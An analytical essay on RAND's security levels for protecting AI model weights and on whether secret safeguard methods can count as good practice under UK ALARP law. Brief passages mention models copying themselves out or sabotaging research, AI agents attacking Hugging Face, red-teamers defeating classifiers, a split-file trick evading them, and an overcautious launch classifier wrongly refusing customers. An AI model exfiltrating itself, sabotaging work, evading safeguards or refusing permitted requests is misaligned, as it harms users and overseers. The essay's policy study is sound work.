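RAND's security levels are based partly on what competent companies do and partly on what experts would like them to do, in proportions that vary by level. The two sources give a benchmark different kinds of authority.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of basic security and current best practice. RAND understood from them that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in place. A frontier developer would therefore find it hard to justify failing to meet SL2. The experts disagreed about the details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more security and others slightly less.

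The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what would work at SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others said so few was unnecessary or unworkable. SL5 can't describe existing practice, since nobody had achieved it at the time.

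The measures likely to reduce productivity and collaboration most were the most controversial. The 14 interviewees from frontier companies had a stake in that argument because their employers would bear those losses. Security specialists may lean the other way, since their job is to worry about attacks. The promise of anonymity probably made the interviews franker, but RAND therefore doesn't say which experts took which side, so readers can't allow for either bias when judging the result.

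RAND could make its security levels more useful as a guide to practice by asking developers, in confidence, which measures they already apply. It could then mark the measures that most of them use, without naming any developer. A company could then tell whether a measure it lacked was already common among its competitors or only recommended by some experts.

### Keeping the levels up to date

RAND expected to have to correct its lists over time and invited discussion of them. But it described them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so nobody has a formal duty to revise them.

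The meaning of the security levels has begun to shift, so a developer that says only "SL3" now needs to say which document it means. RAND's levels are about keeping weights secret. The Task Force's draft for SL5 also covers research, software, and the data that goes into and out of the models, and aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. A company could therefore meet RAND's SL5 and fall short of the Task Force's. RAND has also added a second scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. To avoid confusion, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level".

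The levels also need updating because attackers improve. Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach that level, that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. In the made-up scores for eavesdropping, criminals rated 1. If better tools raised that to 2, RAND's rule would require the protection at SL3 instead of SL4. A company that had met SL3 in 2024 without this protection would then no longer meet it, although its announcement would be unchanged. Including the list's year in the claim, as in "SL3 (2024)", would at least show that the claim was old.

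Some newer threats don't fit the scale. RAND's five classes of attacker are people and organisations, but AI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a separate kind of insider threat. They think defences against states would also stop much of this behaviour, and they leave specific measures to later versions.

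### Levels for other kinds of safeguard

RAND's own report on algorithmic insights is the closest test of whether the method works elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, identified 44 ways of stealing insights and defined five more security levels. The method transferred, but the new levels depend much more on people's behaviour, because an insight may exist in code, in documents and in several employees' heads, and somebody can give it away in a conversation at a party. The experts rated human methods of theft as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

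The main defence in that report is compartmentalisation, splitting up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the higher levels, a company might restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which could conflict with sharing good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight broadly enough to include a cheaper way of running a classifier, and leave each company to decide which insights to protect and which to share. A company that chose to protect its safeguard designs could hardly lend its engineers to a competitor for a peer review.

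Protecting insights still means preventing theft by familiar attackers, whom an established profession studies. RAND could draw on decades of published work when it assigned measures to levels, and criminals or states had already used the vast majority of the 38 attacks it listed. Misuse of AI has a much shorter record. RAND's 2024 report includes a few measures that resemble misuse safeguards, such as training a model on examples of known attacks. RAND rated these as less reliable than most of its other measures and expected its advice on them to change quickly.

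A scale for biology classifiers might nevertheless look like this, with levels invented for illustration:

| Level | The classifier should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who asks a dangerous question directly |
| 2 | Someone who copies a published jailbreak |
| 3 | A skilled person who works on an attack for a week |
| 4 | An expert team with automated tools and several months |

Developers could test a classifier against such a scale far more easily than their defences against a foreign intelligence service. Red-teamers needed 27 hours to defeat Anthropic's older classifier design and 100 hours to defeat the newer one, and both times would fall short of level 4. But these figures are based on only five successful attacks, and a more talented team might have been much faster, so a scale would need to specify who attacks and for how long.

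Ranking classifiers only by the attackers they stop would reward overcautious ones, like Fable 5's at launch. Overly strict protection of weights mostly inconveniences a company's own staff, but an overcautious classifier inconveniences customers, so each level would also need a maximum rate of wrongly refused requests.

Experts also know less about who would misuse a model for biology than about who steals data, because there have been few cases of biological misuse. They know much more about fraud, spam and hacking, which existed long before AI, and companies employ full-time investigators for them. Monitoring for these abuses might be the best place to try the method next. RAND or a similar body could interview investigators from several developers and publish the types of control they recommend against each class of abuser.

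A public benchmark for safeguards would have to keep its descriptions general. Developers could aim for a standard such as "Staff review a flagged account within a day", and it would give an abuser little help. But an abuser who read "Staff link accounts that share a payment card" would know to use a different card for each account. Investigators would probably want this more specific advice most, and they could exchange it only in private.

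## Whether unpublished practice can count as relevant good practice under ALARP

A public list like RAND's gives developers something to aim for. HSE goes further and expects firms, at a minimum, to apply relevant good practice, meaning the controls it recognises as satisfying the law. If HSE or a similar body regulated frontier AI this way, it would have to decide whether the minimum can include a safeguard that only its owner understands.

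### How HSE recognises good practice

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice come first. A court will find a firm that ignored one at fault unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Regulators' published guidance comes next, followed by other written material, such as international standards or guidance agreed by a trade association. Unwritten sources come last. The Health and Safety Executive also accepts them, and gives as an example the "well-defined and established standard practice" of an industry.

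Before HSE recognises a practice, it must be satisfied that the practice:

- takes account of the risks, the costs and benefits, and what is technically feasible;
- removes hazards or controls them by engineering where possible, and depends as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment;
- clearly defines its scope and the circumstances in which it is relevant;
- can be clearly specified, for instance because somebody has written it down or because it is well defined and established in an industry.

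Under HSE's preference for engineering controls over procedural ones, a model that never learned how to make a virus more dangerous would rank above a classifier that blocks questions about it, and the classifier would rank above staff who review suspicious accounts.

Publication is not among these conditions. Anthropic has written down the constitution for Fable 5's classifier, so on the wording alone HSE could read it in confidence and recognise it as relevant good practice. But the conditions are written for practices that other firms will use, and a competitor can't tell whether its product falls within the scope of a document it hasn't seen.

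The status of HSE's guidance is uncertain. HSE (2025) says it is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor updates in 2003, and refers readers to the National Archives for the earlier versions. It says it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable, but that framework is only part of the guidance. HSE has also withdrawn a separate note for major hazards such as chemical plants. ONR's guide is current and is next due for review in January 2029.

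Neither regulator's guidance is law. ONR says that relevant good practice "has no legal basis" and is a concept of regulatory policy, although a court would probably find the regulator's view persuasive. It also says that the concept can apply to security duties, so it could cover the protection of model weights. However, ONR considers it less helpful in novel circumstances. An earlier version of HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* described the ALARP guidance as meant for unusual work in which good practice is not yet established, or for work that risks a disaster. Frontier AI arguably fits both descriptions, so a regulator would have to work out much of the standard case by case.

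### Unwritten is not the same as secret

HSE's acceptance of unwritten practice might seem to help a developer that wants its private methods to count. It doesn't, because a firm can write down a method and keep it secret, and a whole trade can know a method that nobody has written down:

| | Known across the industry | Known inside one firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Written down** | A published code for pressure vessels | The constitution behind Fable 5's classifier |
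| **Not written down** | A habit that every crew in a trade follows | An investigator's knack for spotting linked accounts |

HSE's "unwritten sources" are in the bottom left of the table. An employer can learn such a practice by hiring experienced staff or asking around. It can't lawfully learn anything in the right-hand column that way.

Trade secret law doesn't protect what people in the field generally know, so a method that is still a trade secret is probably not yet established practice across the industry. The exception is a method that several firms have each invented and kept secret, so that it is common without anyone knowing.

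### What the courts have said

The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. In the passage that HSE quotes, defendants "discharge the onus on them" by showing a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice, so the Board had to show that it had done enough.

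In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a rare geological fault had brought down part of the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a miner. The House of Lords held that the employer need not have propped the roof, because the danger was very rare and props would have been expensive and given only partial protection. Neither decision depended on whether anyone had published the precaution.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act applies the same burden in criminal cases. Once the prosecution has shown that a firm failed to ensure safety, the firm must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

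The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), about hearing loss in the knitting industry, is the most informative case on shared knowledge. A government code of 1972 had recommended a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, but warned that this would not protect everybody. Mrs Baker had worked for 18 years at about 85 decibels and lost some of her hearing. By three votes to two, the court held that an average employer could rely on the code until 1988, when plans for a lower limit became generally known. It allowed two more years to introduce protection, so average employers were not liable before 1990, and Mrs Baker lost her claim.

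The UK Supreme Court treated two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, differently. They had understood by the beginning of 1983 that some workers would suffer hearing damage below 90 decibels, so the court held them potentially liable from 1985. It applied an older principle that an employer with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take more than average precautions. The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive to treat firms with safety departments worse than firms that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, would have treated all the employers alike because the better-informed firms had learned nothing that wasn't in published material, but most of his colleagues disagreed.

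*Baker* was a claim for compensation in negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a prosecution under the 1974 Act. But the 1961 Act also used the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the majority held that those words allow a court to consider general knowledge and standards at the time. The two dissenting judges would have held employers liable from the late 1970s, since ear protection was not unduly expensive and the evidence of harm was available, but even they relied on material that any employer could have obtained.

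### The argument for counting secret practice

Someone who wants unpublished practice to count could argue as follows:

1. The law asks what is reasonably practicable, whether or not anyone has published it.
2. A regulator or a court can learn in confidence what a firm does, how well it works and what it costs.
3. So it can hold other firms to the same practice.

The account of the law is correct but incomplete. The test in *Edwards* weighs a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and neither depends on whether a practice has been published. But under *Baker*, what the law expects of an employer also depends on what the employer knew or could have known.

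Courts can also get evidence of unpublished practice. In *Baker*, two independent engineers told the trial judge what advice they and their colleagues had given at the time, and one said he had invariably advised clients to work to 90 decibels. Experts who have assessed several AI companies could similarly describe those companies' safeguards, if a court order or their confidentiality agreements allowed it. But the engineers in *Baker* were describing how people applied a public code, and the employees' lawyers could look for other engineers to contradict them. Testimony about a secret safeguard would be harder to contradict, because perhaps a dozen people understand it and most of them will have worked for its owner.

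Proving that a practice exists is still not enough to hold another firm to it, because the firm also needs fair notice, meaning a chance to learn what the regulator expects before the regulator judges it. In *Baker*, the Court of Appeal allowed employers six to nine months to act once they knew, and the Supreme Court allowed two years, but neither period helps a firm that doesn't know what it is supposed to install.

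One might reply that the 1974 Act gives every firm notice of the goal and leaves each to find the means. That is a good answer to a developer that never looked for better safeguards, but it is much less fair to one that read everything published, hired good assessors and still missed a method its competitor was deliberately hiding. Section 40 makes the unfairness worse, because the firm would have to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more, even though it didn't know what else it could have done.

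A firm must also be able to contest the comparison. HSE lets a firm take a different approach if that approach controls the risk at least as well, but to show this the firm has to know how well the accepted practice works. To argue that the practice isn't relevant to its product, the firm has to know what the practice covers. It doesn't need the full design for either argument. In a criminal trial, however, a defendant can normally see the evidence against it, so prosecutors who relied on a rival's secret method would have to reveal much of it, and the rival might prefer that they drop the case.

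HSE doesn't say how many firms must follow a practice for it to count as good practice. Its reference to an industry's established practice suggests more than one or two, but it also warns that even a universal practice may not be good enough. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) makes the working assumption that somebody struck the right balance between costs and risks when the practice was "formally adopted". Nobody outside the firm has struck that balance for a secret method. The firm may have chosen it to win customers, or may have been deliberately overcautious, as Anthropic was with Fable 5's launch classifier. The fewer firms use a practice, the more carefully a regulator would have to evaluate it before applying it to others.

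These considerations have different force depending on who knows the practice and who relies on it, as five cases show.

### A method that only one firm uses

Suppose firm A's repair for the split-file trick lets through 1 attempt in 200, firm B's lets through 6 in 200, and nobody else has A's method. An inspector couldn't call A's method established practice, but could still cite its result when questioning B. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which covers the design of equipment and installations, says that when some firms achieve a higher standard, inspectors can reasonably ask others whether that standard has become good practice. It also says a new installation should be no riskier than the best existing practice for comparable functions. By analogy, B would find its higher failure rate harder to defend in a model it was about to release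 than in one it had been running for a year.

HSE doesn't mean that everyone must copy the leader, and what B must do still depends on cost. In its 2001 document, HSE points out that if state-of-the-art controls were required everywhere, furniture makers would have to keep their factories as clean as those that produce medicines.

A's secrecy can greatly raise the cost to B of reducing the risk. ONR reports a suggestion by John Locke, a former head of HSE, that spending on public safety becomes grossly disproportionate when it exceeds about two times the benefit for low risks and around ten times for higher ones. Suppose B knows of only one repair as effective as A's. It costs £20 million a year and would prevent one expected death a year, which HSE valued at about £1 million in 2001. The cost is 20 times the benefit, so B can decline to make the repair even if the risk is high. A's method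 does the same for £2 million, or twice the benefit, so a firm that had the method and faced a high risk would have to use it.

B doesn't have A's design, so B's true sacrifice includes the money, time and trouble of working it out. But if the regulator told B that somebody had achieved the same result for a tenth of the price, B could no longer claim that no affordable repair existed. It would have to look for a cheaper one and show that it had looked. The regulator could say this without describing A's design, though B might guess whose it was.

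If developer A left its own unpublished method out of its next product, it could hardly claim that using the method was impracticable, since it knows that the method works and what it costs. A secret practice can therefore be part of the ALARP standard for the one firm that knows it.

### A method that six firms share

Suppose next that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have all received A's repair under their confidential agreement. One member, Firm B, ignores it and suffers the attack. B resembles Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, because it knew more than the average developer and did nothing. A court could fairly expect B to have installed the repair within a reasonable time of receiving it. For a software change, that would probably be weeks or months, not the two years that employers got for ear protection.

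*Baker* is a better comparison for a warning that split files defeat classifiers than for a design. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly knew more than other employers about a risk, but the remedy, ear protectors, was available to everybody. If the members had shared only the warning, B would still have had to act on it, but a court would ask whether B could reasonably have found a repair as good as A's.

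Firm X, a developer outside the Forum, has never heard of the repair or the trick. Six developers are about half of those with published safety policies, which may be enough to call the method common. But X could not have learned it, so by the reasoning in *Baker* a court should judge X by what was generally known. X's excuse would be weaker if it had turned down an offer of membership on fair terms or if outside researchers had already published the trick, and stronger if the Forum had refused to admit it.

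Judging members of an information-sharing group more strictly than non-members gives developers a reason not to join, or to have lawyers read its warnings before engineers do. Lord Mance's view in *Baker* would remove that incentive, but only by excusing members who knew of a danger and ignored it. A regulator could narrow the gap between members and non-members by publishing the general idea of a fix once all members have installed it, and judging every developer by it from then on.

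### A method that only the regulator knows to be common

Inspectors might find the same safeguard at three developers, each believing it was the inventor. Only the regulator would know that the practice was common. HSE says it will judge designs that firms must submit to it on "its knowledge as a regulator", including its knowledge of good practice and of other possible designs. It may reject the firm's case, ask the firm to consider another option or use its powers to stop further work. A regulator with similar powers over AI could reject a fourth developer's safeguard because it had seen better ones elsewhere.

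It is fairer for a regulator to use private knowledge to question a developer than to prosecute it. If the regulator asks the fourth developer why it hasn't considered checking all the files in a conversation together, the developer can try the idea, report that it doesn't suit its product, or adopt it. If the regulator says nothing until after an accident and then prosecutes, the developer has a strong complaint. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note HSE has since withdrawn, told inspectors of major hazard sites to discuss with the firm any measures that seemed reasonable and agree the way forward. That is a sensible rule for practices a firm couldn't have found out about by itself.

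The regulator could also tell the whole industry that at least three developers use the safeguard, and describe its type. If each developer had kept the idea as a trade secret, the regulator would have to consider whether the law allowed even that disclosure. But a description covering all three probably reveals less about each than any of them fears, and it lets everyone act on the regulator's knowledge.

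### A method that a firm publishes in outline

Anthropic has published the general design of its classifiers but not Fable 5's constitution or the scores at which the classifier fires. An outline can still be good practice for what it covers. ONR counts design principles, safety policies and risk targets as practices alongside physical equipment, and much official guidance specifies the type of control employers should use but leaves the details to them. A regulator could, for example, recognise screening both requests and answers as good practice for a developer whose model gives serious help with biological weapons.

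A developer with no screening would clearly fall short of that, but one with a poor classifier would not, because the outline doesn't specify how good the screening has to be. A regulator could fill the gap by setting limits on the share of dangerous requests that may get through and the share of harmless ones that may be blocked. The regulator couldn't fairly criticise a developer for drawing the line between medicine and weapons research differently from Anthropic's constitution, which the developer has never seen.

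The outline also has to be more than one company's idea. If only Anthropic screened requests in this way, the regulator would be in the same position as with firm A's repair. Publishing a method makes it easier to copy but doesn't by itself make it accepted practice.

### A method that a firm cites but will not show

In the last case, the firm being judged relies on its own secret technique. Firm B doesn't use any published type of classifier and says it has something better but can't describe it for commercial reasons.

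This defence fails because B bears the burden of proof under *Edwards* and section 40 and has to show that it did enough. HSE wants assurance that a firm's alternative leaves no more risk than the accepted practice would. Under the withdrawn note, a firm relying on good practice had to demonstrate that the practice was relevant and up to date. A bare statement does not demonstrate any of this. B can't rely on fair notice either, because it knows its own method and has chosen not to reveal it.

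B can meet the burden without publishing anything. It could show the method to the regulator or an independent assessor, or it might keep the design to itself and let the assessor run the same 200 attacks on its system and on a published classifier. If the risk is modest, a result at least as good as the classifier's should be enough. It might not be enough if the risk is severe, because HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure where an accident could do great harm. A regulator would then probably want to see both the safeguard's score and how it works.

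### The design basis threat

American nuclear security comes closest to having a binding standard that the public can't read. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, describes the "design basis threat", the attack that certain nuclear facilities must be able to resist. The public text describes this threat only in general terms, including an assault by well-trained and determined attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives operators more detail, such as how many attackers and what weapons to plan for, in documents that it withholds from the public because an attacker who knew the limits could plan to exceed them.

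The arrangement shows that a standard can be secret from the public and still bind firms, as long as the firms know what it says. It also deals with firm X's problem, because an operator gets the details because it holds a licence rather than because it belongs to a club of its competitors. The regulator's authority rests on a published rule, so everybody knows that the threat exists, who sets it and roughly what it covers. But outsiders can't judge whether the regulator has set the threat too low in order to spare the operators expense.

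The design basis threat is only a partial parallel with safeguard techniques. It describes an attacker, much as RAND's security levels do, and each plant designs its own defences, so the regulator doesn't have to pass one operator's methods to another. It is also a legal requirement, whereas relevant good practice is a regulator's view of how to meet one. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a confidential set of attacks that every frontier developer's safeguards had to withstand. The regulator would show developers the kinds of attack and the pass mark, and perhaps hold back some of the prompts so that nobody could train a classifier on them.

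### When the answer is yes

An unpublished practice could fairly count as relevant good practice if it met these conditions:

- The regulator has examined it, in confidence if necessary, and found that it controls the risk at a cost that other firms could reasonably bear.
- Several competent developers use it, or the regulator has explained why others could match what one firm has achieved.
- Every firm that the regulator will judge knows what type of measure it is, what it covers and how well it works, and has had time to adopt it or find an equivalent.
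- A firm that disagrees can take its case to a court or an independent expert who can see the evidence.
- The public knows that the standard exists, who set it and when.

A level of protection can meet all of these while the design behind it stays private. The regulator might, for example, expect every developer to stop 199 out of 200 split-file attempts and let each decide how. A design that one firm keeps to itself can meet them only as evidence of what is possible and as a standard for that firm's own products. If the regulator wanted other developers to copy the design, it would have to show them the design, including those outside the Forum.
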